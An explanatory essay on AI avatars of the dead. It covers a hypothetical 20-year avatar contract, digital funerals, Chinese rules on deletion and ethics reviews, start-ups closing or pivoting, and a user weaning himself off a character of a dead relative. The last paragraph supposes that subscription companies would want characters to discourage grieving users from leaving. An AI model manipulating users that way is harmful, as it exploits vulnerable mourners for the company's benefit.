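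In one imaginary case, an elderly man secretly buys a 20-year subscription from a company called Stay so that an avatar of him can keep his children and grandchildren company. After he dies, one of his children doesn't want the avatar but gets a stream of messages in their father's voice. The other talks to it, becomes exhausted and then feels guilty about wanting to stop. The company won't switch it off because their father signed the contract.

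Stay's avatar lasts too long for its customers, which is the opposite of the problem HereAfter's customers have. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want services to respect the wishes of both the person imitated and the person using the avatar, and to let users refuse at the start or leave later. They also propose procedures for retiring an avatar with dignity, perhaps through a digital funeral.

The accounts from July 2026 suggest that a digital funeral could help some people. Luo sent one word to her grandfather's avatar and got a red exclamation mark. A last conversation on a day she had chosen would have been kinder and cost ByteDance almost nothing. Other users would find such a ceremony ridiculous or upsetting, so it should be optional, and a company that charged extra for it would deserve criticism.

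The proposals work less well for the father who paid for 20 years. If his son never wanted the messages, the company should stop sending them to him. But the son's sister may want to keep the avatar. Chen Xiyi's idea of negotiation among the people affected is more useful than a right to opt out for deciding whether to end the service for everybody.

Later proposals focus more on what the company must do than on how the ending feels. The Beijing standard sets out a detailed procedure for deletion but includes nothing for the mourner. The CAC draft would require a shutdown after abuse or after someone withdraws consent, but neither Ma nor Huang Chunlin mentions any duty on a company that goes out of business. Huang, the scholar who warns of dependence, wants mourners to treat avatars as temporary from the beginning, so it would be natural for the family to agree on an end date when ordering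 one.

Regulators could also use ethics reviews. On 2 April 2026, ten Chinese departments issued trial rules on ethics reviews for AI, which, as Duan and colleagues explain, turn broad principles into checks that a company can carry out and others can verify. Reviewers could ask an avatar company how it would notify families, return their files and pay for a few more months of server time if it failed. The funding matters most, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the servers. The company could set aside part of each customer's fee from the start, especially if it sells lifelong access for a single payment.

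The industry has mostly responded by looking for new customers. 虎嗅网 found that competitors published guides to recovering recordings from HereAfter and ended them with offers to try their own products. One competitor, Afterlife AI, charges $14.99 or $29.99 a month after a free trial. The guides may be useful, but a family that moves its recordings to another small start-up faces the same risk that the company will close.

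Other companies are shifting their focus to living customers. Fortune (2024) described how Eternos built an interactive AI version of its first client, a 61-year-old entrepreneur named Bommer, so that his family could keep learning from his experience. Eternos has since renamed itself Uare.ai and raised $10.3 million, and it now mainly targets creators and professionals who want to sell their knowledge through an AI double. This shift may make the company more likely to survive, but it may also leave the families of early clients with a product that no longer interests the company's leaders.

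Some users will end the relationship themselves. Anthony, a 55-year-old laboratory technician, spent $30 to create a character based on a relative who had died in 2024, and they chatted about painting and the relative's old blues band. He still feared forgetting what they had done together, but he had begun to feel he needed the character less and was thinking of cancelling. When he told it that perhaps he could slowly let go, it replied that the idea made some sense. A company that charges by the month has a financial reason to prefer that its characters discourage users from leaving.
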